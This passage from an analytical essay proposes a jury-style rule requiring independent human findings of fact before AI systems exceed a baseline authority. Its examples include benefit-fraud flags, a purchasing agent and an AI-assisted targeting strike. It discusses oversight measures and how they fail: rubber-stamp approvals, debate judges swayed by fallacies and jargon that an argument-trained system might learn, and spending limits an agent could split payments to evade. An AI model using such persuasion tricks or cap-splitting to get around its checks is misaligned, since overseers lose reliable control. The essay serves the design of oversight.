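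| Federal grand juries | Many over a term of months | The prosecutor's | Little | Very rarely before 2025 |
| Federal trial juries | One case | Both sides' | Little, apart from arguing with other jurors | About 17% of defendants |

Hearing both sides may make people more willing to refuse, but the 17% is poor evidence for it. Defendants with hopeless cases mostly plead guilty, so the cases that reach a jury are unusually doubtful.

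Reviews can be quick even when requests are few. Utah's judges averaged about two warrants a week over the whole period, though these came in bunches during their shifts. That is far fewer requests than a developer gets from an AI agent, yet half of the judges' reviews took about three minutes or less.

The evidence is better on supplied answers than on independence, because the researchers in Pakistan randomly chose which doctors would see the errors. The two groups had the same cases and similar training, so the bad advice most likely caused the difference between them. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on independence, for example by having some insurance doctors work for the insurer and others for an outside body while reviewing the same claims. The grand juries of 2025 show that people who don't depend on the prosecutor can refuse even after a one-sided hearing, but we can't tell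 from them how often an employee in the same position would have given in.

People probably also reject less often when a rejection would delay their work. Users of Anthropic's agent reject only 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of its plans for a whole task. Rejecting a command mostly holds up the work, whereas rejecting a plan gets them a better plan. A plan is also easier to understand than a line of code. But people can dislike a plan that contains no mistake, so many of those rejections are probably a use of discretion and weak evidence that anyone checked a fact.

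Reviewers who refuse more often don't necessarily review better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to hiring recommendations had worse hires on average.

High approval rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose that 98 out of every 100 warrant applications in Utah deserve approval. A perfect judge would approve those 98, and a judge who approved everything unread would approve only two more. The actual approval rate of 98% could therefore come from careful judges, or from careless ones who refuse a few applications that deserved approval. De Figueiredo and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval and could not obtain the text of the refused ones. If the courts kept those documents, they could give a random sample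 of old applications to other judges, without the original decisions, and measure how often the two judges agreed.

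## What would a rule modelled on Apprendi require of an AI system?

In the United States, a state agency that has overpaid someone's food benefits can recover the money whether or not the person lied. Before the agency can bar that person from the programme for a year, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a hearing official to find "clear and convincing evidence" that the person intentionally broke the rules. The person can waive the hearing, but someone who made an honest mistake should only have to repay the overpayment.

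A rule for AI systems could have the same structure:

*An AI system may act alone up to a fixed limit, its baseline authority. It may go further only if people outside the unit that runs it find every triggering fact, from the evidence and to a stated standard of proof.*

This rule is constructed for comparison with the jury rule and is not an existing proposal. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to compare the income that claimants report with their employers' wage records. If the two don't match, the system may pause one payment for up to 14 days and ask the claimant to explain. Disqualifying her for a year requires a finding that she intended to deceive the agency.

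### Setting the limit and listing the facts

The baseline has to be something an outsider can check afterwards, such as "one payment, for 14 days", since anyone can count payments and days. "Low-risk actions" works badly as a baseline because somebody has to judge the risk, and if the AI system does that, it sets its own limit. Turan found that on deliberately hard cases, an AI scorer could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer.

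Even a 14-day pause may be too much for the system to impose alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, federal law requires agencies to verify the results of a computer match before suspending or reducing someone's federal benefits, and to let the person contest those results. The law has exceptions, but an agency it covers might have to limit its AI system to sending a letter.

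The next step is to list the triggering facts. These have to be the facts that justify the heavier penalty, which may not be the ones the system is good at detecting. Michigan learned this at some cost. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud. As Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports, the agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed:

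| How the agency first decided | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud, so the program had often been wrong only about their intent. In other cases, the person had not been overpaid in the weeks at issue. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits.

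Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't show how much the investigators helped. But a 44% reversal rate is very high for decisions a person had looked at. Michigan stopped fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and now leaves them to trained staff, according to its earlier announcement, *unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The constructed rule would require more, because trained staff can still start from the computer's accusation.

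The system may always impose less than the baseline without human sign-off. It can release a payment early or drop a flag, just as a judge can find facts that lower a sentence. The agency should still monitor whom the system lets off, because this rule would not prevent it from being lenient mainly towards one group.

### Who finds the facts, and how sure they must be

Under the food benefit regulations, the hearing official can't have a personal stake in the case, have been directly involved in the original decision, or be the immediate supervisor of the caseworker who made it. The official can still work for the same agency. The constructed rule is a little stricter, because the finders must come from outside the unit that runs the AI system, and that unit's managers must have no say over the finders' pay or promotion. The finders could be staff from another agency, or members of the public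 who serve for a week.

Each finder gets the claimant's forms, her payslips, the employer's records and her explanation, and answers one question, whether she knew the figure was false and gave it to get money. The finder doesn't see the system's score or draft conclusion before answering. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes getting people to consider the evidence for themselves as one of two main ways to reduce over-reliance on AI, along with helping them understand how reliable the system is. Similarly, under the food benefit regulations, when someone appeals from a local hearing to a state one, the state official must ignore the local decision.

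If the agency hides the system's conclusion but sends finders only the cases that the system flagged, they will still know the conclusion as soon as a file arrives. The agency can fix this by mixing in some cases that the system did not flag. It also has to send the whole file, because a selection made by the system could contain the wage record and leave out the claimant's letter about it.

The standard of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that disqualifying an honest claimant is *k* times as bad as letting a dishonest one off, and that a finder puts the chance of deceit at *p*. Disqualifying the claimant then does less expected harm only if

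p > k(1 − p), which is the same as p > k / (k + 1).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, the civil standard. If the wrongful penalty is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and if it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 91%. The "clear and convincing" standard for food benefits is between the civil and criminal standards. That seems reasonable for a year without benefits, which is worse than most civil judgments but not as bad as prison.

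Each finder answers separately, and all of them must answer yes. A single "no" is final, as an acquittal is, and the agency can't send the same evidence to a new panel.

### The exceptions

In a rule for AI systems, the equivalent of a prior conviction is a fact that a court or an earlier panel found after the person had a chance to dispute it. Food benefit agencies rely on records of such findings, because a second intentional violation normally brings two years' disqualification instead of one. If a state can't find adequate documents to support a past disqualification, it has to remove the record from the shared database.

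Another agency's fraud score would not qualify for the exception, since nobody has tested it against the claimant's evidence. The exception should also stay as narrow as it did in *Erlinger*. An old finding can prove that a panel found deceit, but it cannot prove every date and amount in the file.

An admission has to cover the triggering fact. A claimant who writes "I put down the wrong amount" has admitted an error but hasn't said whether it was intentional. Similarly, Ralph Blakely admitted using a gun but did not admit acting with deliberate cruelty.

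Waiver is the exception most likely to leave the rule applying to few cases, as guilty pleas largely have in the courts. The food benefit regulations let states offer accused people a form for waiving the hearing. The form has one option for people who admit the facts and another for people who deny them but accept the disqualification. Before offering it, the agency must have someone other than the household's caseworker review the evidence and decide that it justifies a hearing. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees the programme, says in a memo that investigators should not offer a waiver unless they are willing to take the evidence to a hearing official.

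An AI system makes this safeguard more important because it can produce many accusations with little effort. Without the safeguard, the benefits agency could post a waiver form to everyone the system flags and disqualify whoever is frightened or confused enough to sign. The constructed rule would also forbid the agency from threatening a longer disqualification for people who refuse to sign.

### What the rule does to 400 flagged claimants

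Suppose the system flags 400 people for deceit in a year. It is right about 300 of them, and the other 100 made honest mistakes.

Under ordinary human sign-off, one approver spends a minute on each case. She rejects 10% of the wrong flags and 1% of the right ones, so she disqualifies 90 honest people and 297 dishonest ones. The 10% is an assumption, but not an especially pessimistic one, since only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

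Under the constructed rule, three finders each spend 30 minutes on every case. Each one wrongly accepts 30% of the honest claimants' cases and correctly accepts 90% of the others. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three accept a case is the product of their individual chances:

- Honest claimants: 100 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7, or about 3 wrongful disqualifications.
- Dishonest claimants: 300 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 218.7, or about 219 correct ones.

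The finders' error rates are also assumed, and nobody seems to have measured real ones for a task like this. The table includes panels of one and two finders for comparison.

| Who checks | Wrongful disqualifications | Correct disqualifications | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 90 | 297 | 7 |
| One finder | 30 | 270 | 200 |
| Two finders who must agree | 9 | 243 | 400 |
| Three finders who must agree | 3 | 219 | 600 |

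Using three finders instead of the approver cuts the share of disqualifications that fall on honest people from 23% to about 1%. It also takes the agency 90 times as many hours and lets 78 more dishonest claimants escape the penalty, although the agency can still recover the money it overpaid them.

The extra work comes to about seven hours for each wrongful disqualification it prevents. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is roughly $340 to stop an honest person losing a year's benefits, which seems cheap. But the returns fall quickly as finders are added. The first finder prevents 60 more wrongful penalties than the approver does, at about three hours each. The third prevents only about six more, at 32 hours each, and lets another 24 dishonest people off. On these numbers, having someone read the evidence matters much more than having three people do it.

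The agency could cut the total from 600 hours to about 476 by stopping as soon as one finder says no, provided the later finders don't know that earlier ones said yes.

The figures also show why a panel's "no" has to be final. If the agency could take each rejected case to a fresh panel, an honest claimant's chance of disqualification would rise from under 3% with one panel to about 24% with ten.

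The case for finders gets stronger if the system is less accurate. Suppose 85% of its flags were wrong, as the reversals of Michigan's computer-only findings suggest. Then 340 of 400 flagged people would be honest. The approver would disqualify 306 of them, and the three finders would disqualify about 9.

### When finders make the same mistakes

Multiplying the three chances together is valid only if the finders err independently, which is a strong assumption. They all read the same file, so if an employer's quarterly report makes it look as though a claimant worked in a week when she didn't, it may mislead all three. They may also share a prejudice about people who claim benefits.

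To see how much this matters, suppose all three finders give the same answer in some share of cases, with a single finder's error rates, and answer independently in the rest.

| Share of cases in which finders answer as one | Wrongful disqualifications | Correct disqualifications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 219 |
| Half | 16 | 244 |
| All | 30 | 270 |

In the last row, the agency pays for 600 hours of work and gets the same result as it would from one finder working 200 hours. Adding more people like the first three would not help. The agency would do better to choose finders with different backgrounds or to give the panel better evidence, for instance by having someone telephone the claimant and the employer.

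Shared errors are also the main reason not to replace the finders with several copies of one AI model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of AI judges on scientific questions. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which did not have to agree, improved from 58% to 64% after discussion, while seven copies of one model did not improve.

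### Should finders hear two AI systems argue?

Jurors hear from both sides, but a benefit claimant may have no lawyer and may not answer the agency's letter. The agency could have one AI system argue that she meant to deceive the agency and another argue that she didn't. AI safety researchers call this method debate, and have proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

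Researchers have recently compared debate judged by humans with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong. The single-adviser setup is closer to ordinary sign-off.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. They gave an initial answer, then went through three rounds with either one AI adviser or two opposing ones, and could ask the advisers questions. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across all their experiments and used statements about science and technology that few non-experts would know.

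| Share of correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman: two opposing AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman: one AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro: two opposing AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro: one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. But the judges in Carro's debate group ended only modestly above the 50% they would have got by guessing. They had started below it, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. In Rahman's experiment, debate clearly beat the single adviser among people with mainstream views, but the difference among sceptics was small enough to be due to chance.

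In 140 sessions reported by Rahman and colleagues, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. In about half of them, the person switched to the wrong answer despite having already written down their own view. Making the finder commit to an answer first may therefore not protect it if she can change it later, so the rule has to make her answer final before she learns what the system concluded.

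Carro and colleagues also found some support for having finders answer separately. Accuracy was highest when people's individual votes were combined after the debate, with more weight given to confident people, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. The study did not include a test of a rule under which a single "no" blocks the outcome.

Their results are less encouraging about standards of proof. Among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, only 75% were right. A finder who feels firmly convinced may be wrong much more often than she thinks, so telling her to apply a high standard doesn't guarantee that she meets it.

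Debate also creates a new way to mislead people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about which suspect had committed a crime in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or early information that would influence how people read the rest. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, across debates where that side accused the culprit and debates where it accused an innocent person.

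The true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 points. It may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI model. Still, a system trained to win arguments might learn such tricks by itself. If the benefits agency used debate, it would have to make sure the accusing system was no more persuasive than the defending one, which is hard when the agency controls both.

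*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges, found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI critic may have that advantage on an obscure physics question, but it is much less clear that it knows better than a careful human reader whether a claimant misunderstood a form. Debate would also add 220 hours to the 600 in the worked example if each session lasted about 11 minutes, as Rahman's did. The claimant's own account is probably more useful, and the agency should try hard to get it before having two AI systems guess at it.

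### How to tell whether a finding is real

An agency could adopt all of this and still end up with finders who skim the file and write "yes". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), offers a good answer to the same problem for AI agents at banks. It counts an agent as operating under human approval only if the logs show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If they approve everything by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. Similar evidence also matters under Colorado's rules on automated decisions.

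The time a finder spends with a file open is easy to record. A very short time is strong evidence that the finder did not read the file properly, but a long time shows much less, since a finder can leave a file open without reading it.

Rejection rates are as ambiguous here as they were for Utah's search warrants, because the agency doesn't know how many flags were wrong. A finder who rejected 25% of cases at random would match the share of wrong flags in the worked example but would be no better than chance at identifying them.

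Planted test cases avoid this problem because the agency knows the answers. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting incorrect proposals, seeing whether reviewers catch them, and intercepting any they approve before they take effect. The benefits agency could do the same using old cases in which conclusive evidence turned up later, with that evidence and the names removed.

The agency would need only a few planted cases to expose a careless reviewer. Suppose each reviewer gets ten cases in which the system wrongly flags an honest claimant, and has to reject at least five of those flags. A finder who catches 70% of wrong flags would pass about 95% of the time, while an approver who catches 10% would pass about one time in 600. The agency also has to plant cases of real deceit, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting every flag.

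The same tests can reveal shared errors. If each finder wrongly accepts 30 of 100 planted cases and their errors are independent, the finders should unanimously accept about three of them. If they unanimously accept 16, their errors overlap about as much as in the middle row of the earlier table, and the agency is getting less protection than it thinks.

Finders may learn to recognise planted cases, particularly if the agency writes them itself and makes the mistakes too obvious. Cases that somebody resolved may also be easier than those nobody ever did. But of the three measures, only planted cases test whether people reach the right answer.

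If the finders fail a test, the system should go back to its baseline authority until new finders pass, and the agency should reopen the disqualifications decided since the last successful test. If the agency disqualifies someone without a finding, the disqualification should lapse automatically. There should be no exception for harmless errors, because it would let the agency guess what its finders would have said, probably with help from the same AI system.

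### An AI agent with a spending limit

The rule also works for AI agents that don't make decisions about people. Suppose a company's purchasing agent makes 200 payments a week. It may pay known suppliers up to $500 per purchase and $20,000 a week in total. Anything larger requires three triggering facts: the company ordered the goods, the goods arrived, and the bank account belongs to the supplier.

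An $8,000 invoice then arrives for 40 office chairs. Under ordinary sign-off, a manager sees a prompt to pay $8,000 and clicks "approve". Under the rule modelled on Apprendi, someone at the warehouse counts the chairs and writes down the number without seeing the invoice. Someone in another department checks the order, then calls the supplier on the number in the original contract to confirm the bank details. The agent can pay if the answers match. After these findings, a manager might still use discretion to delay the payment, for example because the chairs are uncomfortable.

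This can take less time than approving everything. If 190 of the 200 payments fall within the limit and the other ten need 15 minutes of checking each, the findings take two and a half hours a week. Approving all 200 payments at a minute each would take more than three hours, and the reviewer would probably be tired by the time they reached the chairs. In return, the company accepts that the agent could waste as much as $20,000 in a week before anyone makes a finding.

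Software can enforce the limit directly, which is an advantage over a legal rule. Hsu and colleagues list caps on the size and speed of transactions among the controls a bank can place on an agent. For instance, the company could give the agent a payment card and have the bank decline any charge above $500.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a fairly similar arrangement. An approval gate blocks some actions, allows others automatically, and sends the rest to a person, depending on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. The rule modelled on Apprendi would sort actions the same way, but the person would answer a question of fact instead of giving permission.

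Huang and Zhou also recommend overall budget caps, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. The weekly cap serves this purpose. If there were no weekly cap and no limit per purchase, the agent could pay for the chairs in 16 instalments of $500 and never need a finding. The food benefit regulations similarly bar the state from splitting one repeated violation into several and penalising each separately.

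"Doing less" needs more care here than in the benefits case. Releasing a claimant's payment early helps her, but if an agent declines to pay a valid invoice, the company may owe a late fee or lose a supplier. The company should decide in advance how long the agent can hold a payment before it has to tell someone.

### How an agency could empty the rule

Like the Apprendi rule, the constructed rule protects only the existing limit, so an agency could get round it by raising that limit, as some legislatures did by widening their sentencing ranges. The agency could rewrite its policy to let the system suspend payments for up to a year to anyone with an unexplained gap in reported income. It could then suspend all 400 flagged people's payments for a year without any finding about intent and still comply with the rule.

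It could also do this less openly. If the policy lets the system renew a 14-day pause, 26 consecutive pauses add up to 364 days. The purchasing company could raise its $500 limit to $10,000 after a busy month, when the checks had become annoying.

Nothing in *Apprendi* would prevent this, so the constructed rule has to go further than its model in at least four ways:

- **An outside body sets the baseline.** For a benefits agency this could be the legislature or a regulator, which would have to publish the limit and the reasons for it. For a company it could be the board, or at least someone whose work doesn't get easier when the limit rises.
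- **The limit counts the total effect on a person.** A cap of 14 days without payment in any year would cover one pause or several. Jaron Burnett wanted the courts to add up his prison terms in the same way.
- **Outcomes that the agency can't undo never enter the baseline.** Hsu and colleagues sort an agent's actions largely by how reversible they are. The agency should judge this from the claimant's side, since it can repay two months of missed benefits but can't reverse an eviction.
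- **Any widening suspends the system's authority until someone reviews it.** Hsu and colleagues would normally treat an agent's safety assurance as void if a bank gives it a more consequential type of action or removes a critical control.

The food benefit regulations also remove the agency's incentive to delay. A household that asks for a hearing within the notice period usually keeps receiving benefits until the decision, so the agency can't impose the penalty just by being slow. The household may have to repay the money if it loses.

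A legislature that wants year-long suspensions without findings can still authorise them, but it would have to tell every claimant, honest or not, that a computer may stop their benefits for a year over an unexplained gap in their records. Scalia relied on the same political safeguard in his burglary example, and it works only if voters notice and object.

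## Where does the comparison break down?

A jury-style rule suits the benefits agency unusually well because whether a claimant lied is a question about the past, the claimant can give her side, and a month's delay does little harm. Many other decisions that people want a human to approve lack at least one of these features.

### Predictions and discretion

A rule copied from Apprendi would leave much of what AI systems do unchecked, because Apprendi lets judges make predictions and use discretion within the sentencing range. It would not have helped Eric Loomis with his risk scores for that reason. A bank considering a loan also has to make a prediction, since nobody can establish from the applicant's file whether she will repay it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq observed that most government uses of machine learning in 2020 were predictions, not findings about the past. Other decisions,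 such as which of two good candidates to hire, come down to discretion.

Huq does give a reason for treating past facts differently. Following several philosophers, Huq argues that a penalty deters people only if it rests on evidence that would have been different had the facts been different. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, someone in another room can sensibly bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who sees the blue screen has better evidence in one respect, because she would have seen a different colour if there had been one. If the benefits agency disqualified everyone whose profile resembled that of past cheats, an honest claimant with the wrong profile would lose her benefits whatever she wrote on the form, so she would have less reason to write the truth.

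A fact-finder who reads a claimant's payslips and letters has evidence about that person, while a fraud score is often closer to a statistical bet. But Huq points out that a machine could read the payslips too, and that people also rely on statistics. So his argument supports examining individual evidence more than it supports having a human examine it.

For loans, bail and hiring, the objection mostly holds. A lender could have people find the facts behind a refusal, such as missed payments, but that would not fix a bad formula, and the same is true of Virginia's risk scores. Someone has to test the formula against what borrowers later did. A jury-style rule is useful for accusations and other claims about what has happened or exists, such as that a worker padded her hours or that a building is a barracks.

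### Who may give up the check?

A criminal defendant can waive a jury because the right exists to protect him, but human sign-off protects different people in different settings. Reviewing a finding of deceit protects the benefit claimant accused of it, and reviewing a count of office chairs protects the company paying for them. If an AI agent helps run a power grid, a check on it protects everyone who uses electricity.

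The obvious solution is to let people waive only the checks that protect them. The claimant could admit deceit and skip the hearing, and the company could stop counting chairs. The grid operator could not waive a check that protects its customers, even though doing so would save time.

The jury rule works less well as a model when the people it would protect don't know that anyone is making a decision about them. People who live near a suspected military site can't ask for a finding before a missile arrives, so the operator must have a duty to get one whether or not anybody asks.

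Huq gives a reason to prefer duties more generally. He doubts that scattered individuals can use a personal right to correct a large imbalance of power. In criminal procedure, he writes, half a century of experience suggests that the state finds other ways to apply pressure when a right blocks one. Privacy rights that depend on consent have a similar problem, because people accept a small immediate reward at the risk of permanent harm. King's data on plea bargains fit Huq's view.

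The difference between the two rules is therefore real, but it mainly counts against copying the jury right's generous treatment of waiver.

### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, defects in how machines decide, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right.

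On accuracy, Huq starts from what American courts promise, which is a process that keeps the overall error rate acceptably low rather than a correct answer in every case. The relevant question is therefore whether people or machines make fewer mistakes across many cases. For tasks that both can do, he thinks machines will often do better. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which about 20% of the people judges released offended again. The researchers estimated that relying on an algorithm's forecasts could have halved that rate. Human decisions can also be very inconsistent. In another study he cites, the relevant facts of asylum cases explained only about a third of the variation in outcomes.

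Insisting on human judgment can lead to worse results. In 2018, under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that had been very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer.

Huq also doubts that the law places much value on taking part in person for its own sake, since most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer. He answers the objection that machines are opaque by arguing that human minds are opaque too, and that engineers can choose simpler models or test how changing an input affects the output.

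He does accept that machines should not decide where there is too little data, where nobody can measure the thing of interest, or where the decision involves moral judgment. In other cases he prefers a well-calibrated machine decision, which at a minimum would come from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards of performance.

In his 2020 article, Huq found no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning, but experiments on doctors and recruiters have since found some. The newer evidence mostly supports his argument, because a reviewer who copies the machine adds little accuracy.

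His case is weaker when an error harms one person, because the system's average accuracy doesn't help her. He retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. A well-calibrated system would make fewer such errors, but some people would still need a way to expose the ones it made.

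Huq seems right that nobody needs a human to make every decision. His argument is much weaker against a rule that requires human findings only above a baseline and only about past or present facts. He also accepts that a human decision may be justified in particular settings.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled earlier research, which according to MIT Sloan came to 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and a machine together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Supporters of human sign-off often assume that the combination will beat either alone.

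Combinations of people and AI did well on tasks where people were better than the AI, but giving people the final decision tended to lower the result where they were worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of spotting fake reviews, which AI alone did with 73% accuracy.

These experiments used old AI systems, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But the pattern may matter more now, because AI outperforms people on many more tasks.

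A newer study had a more hopeful result. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AIs. People and machines made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

Mistakes can cancel out this way only if people reach their own diagnosis instead of repeating the machine's, which is a reason to prefer an independent finding to an ordinary sign-off. But a jury-style rule doesn't pool opinions in the same way. It lets a single finder block the outcome, which prevents some wrong decisions but also blocks some correct ones.

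### Does a check on power have to improve accuracy?

The table below shows how much this matters for the 400 flagged benefit claimants. It counts honest people disqualified and dishonest people let off, using the same assumed error rates as before. The "weighted" columns count each wrongful disqualification as ten errors.

| Who decides | Errors if 300 flags are right | Weighted | Errors if 390 flags are right | Weighted |
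|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| One finder | 60 | 330 | 42 | 69 |
| Three finders who must agree | 84 | 108 | 106 | 108 |

If the system is right about 300 people, one finder gives the fewest errors, but three finders are by far the best choice if a wrongful penalty is considered ten times as bad as letting off a dishonest claimant. If the system is right about 390, using either one finder or three adds errors. Three finders do slightly worse than the machine alone even when wrongful penalties count ten times as much, because they let off about 106 dishonest claimants to protect ten honest ones.

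As AI improves, a demanding human check prevents fewer mistakes, and at some point it causes more than it prevents. Anyone who defends the check only as a way to reduce mistakes should then be willing to drop it.

The best-supported reason for the jury, however, was control of state power, and *Schriro v. Summerlin* would be hard to defend if the reason were accuracy. A benefits agency that reports 97.5% accuracy this year could lower its standards next year, or use the system against people who have complained. Fact-finders from outside the agency make both harder. An accuracy study would hardly capture this benefit, because such studies usually measure systems that are being used honestly.

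However, finders restrain an agency usefully only if they refuse more often when an accusation is false than when it is true. An agency that flipped a coin before each penalty would impose only half as many, but the coin would not be a safeguard because it would block true and false accusations equally often. Finders therefore have to do better than chance by a good margin, but not better than the machine.

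A society could still decide that the restraint is too burdensome. It seems worth having when someone could lose benefits for a year, but probably not for a $20 late fee, where Huq's well-calibrated machine would be enough.

### A thousand targets in a day

A check that takes 30 minutes is no use to someone who has one minute. The most extreme recent example is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence and recommends targets. Tom O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the system's help.

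A single reviewer working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets in one day, less than half the median time Utah's judges spent on a search warrant. On an eight-hour shift, the reviewer would have had 29 seconds per target. The pace later fell. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about four minutes per target for a single reviewer working around the clock.

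Real militaries have more than one reviewer, and the work can begin before the day of the strike. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the United States has compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and people would normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

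If three people each spent 30 minutes on every one of 1,000 targets, they would need 1,500 hours. About 190 people could do that in one eight-hour shift, which is a lot of people to train but not many for a campaign of that size. But Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that the military's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one.

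For fixed targets, then, speed depends largely on how many people the military is willing to assign. The objection is much stronger for moving targets, such as a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes. Albergotti notes that the military mostly designs its AI to find such targets.

### What went wrong in Minab

One of the targets on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that an American strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

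Most accounts agree that the original mistake was an outdated record. The school's site had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as one, although walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database.

People disagree about how much AI had to do with the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought AI probably wouldn't have made this error and might have caught it by comparing old and new images. Officials quoted by the *New York Times* that month also blamed human error.

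In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg a less favourable account of Maven's role. Torpey reports that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff relied on the system too much and expected it to flag out-of-date records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

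In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so any conclusion is provisional. But the accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, the software produced a recommendation from it, and the people who should have questioned that recommendation apparently did not.

If Petraeus is right, a human signed off on the strike and that did not prevent the mistake. Under a jury-style rule, a finder would have had to decide whether the military was using the building at the time. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a finder who looked for current evidence might have learned the answer in minutes. But given only the database entry, a finder would probably have confirmed the mistake even with a whole day to decide.

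Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the attack left less time for extra confirmation, so speed may have contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. A later check can't help the people already killed, but it can stop the same outdated database from leading to another strike.

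### Power that someone can take back

Juries restrain a state that keeps its police and prisons whatever they decide, but an AI system has only the access that someone has given it and can usually take away. A similar check on AI may therefore seem unnecessary.

Events after Minab give some reason for doubt. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires the military to pause and allow an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

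The government did act against another supplier, Anthropic. Klare reports that Maven had included Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024, and that the government barred the company from military work because it refused to help with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Officials can evidently remove an AI supplier, but in this case they did so because the supplier wanted tighter limits than they did.

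An off switch mainly protects whoever controls it, and the families in Minab did not control one. The comparison with a jury makes more sense if the rule is meant to restrain the organisation that uses the AI. The military and the benefits agency both already have power, and software lets them use more of it with fewer staff. Huq similarly says that relying only on machines makes state power cheaper to exercise. Keeping a person involved adds friction, which he thinks might be worthwhile if it prevented a rapid increase in lethal drone strikes.

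The objection is sound when the organisation risks only its own money. If a company's AI purchasing agent misbehaves, the company can cancel the agent's payment card and has good reason to. It may still want someone to count what the agent bought, but as ordinary bookkeeping.

### Evidence that people can't judge

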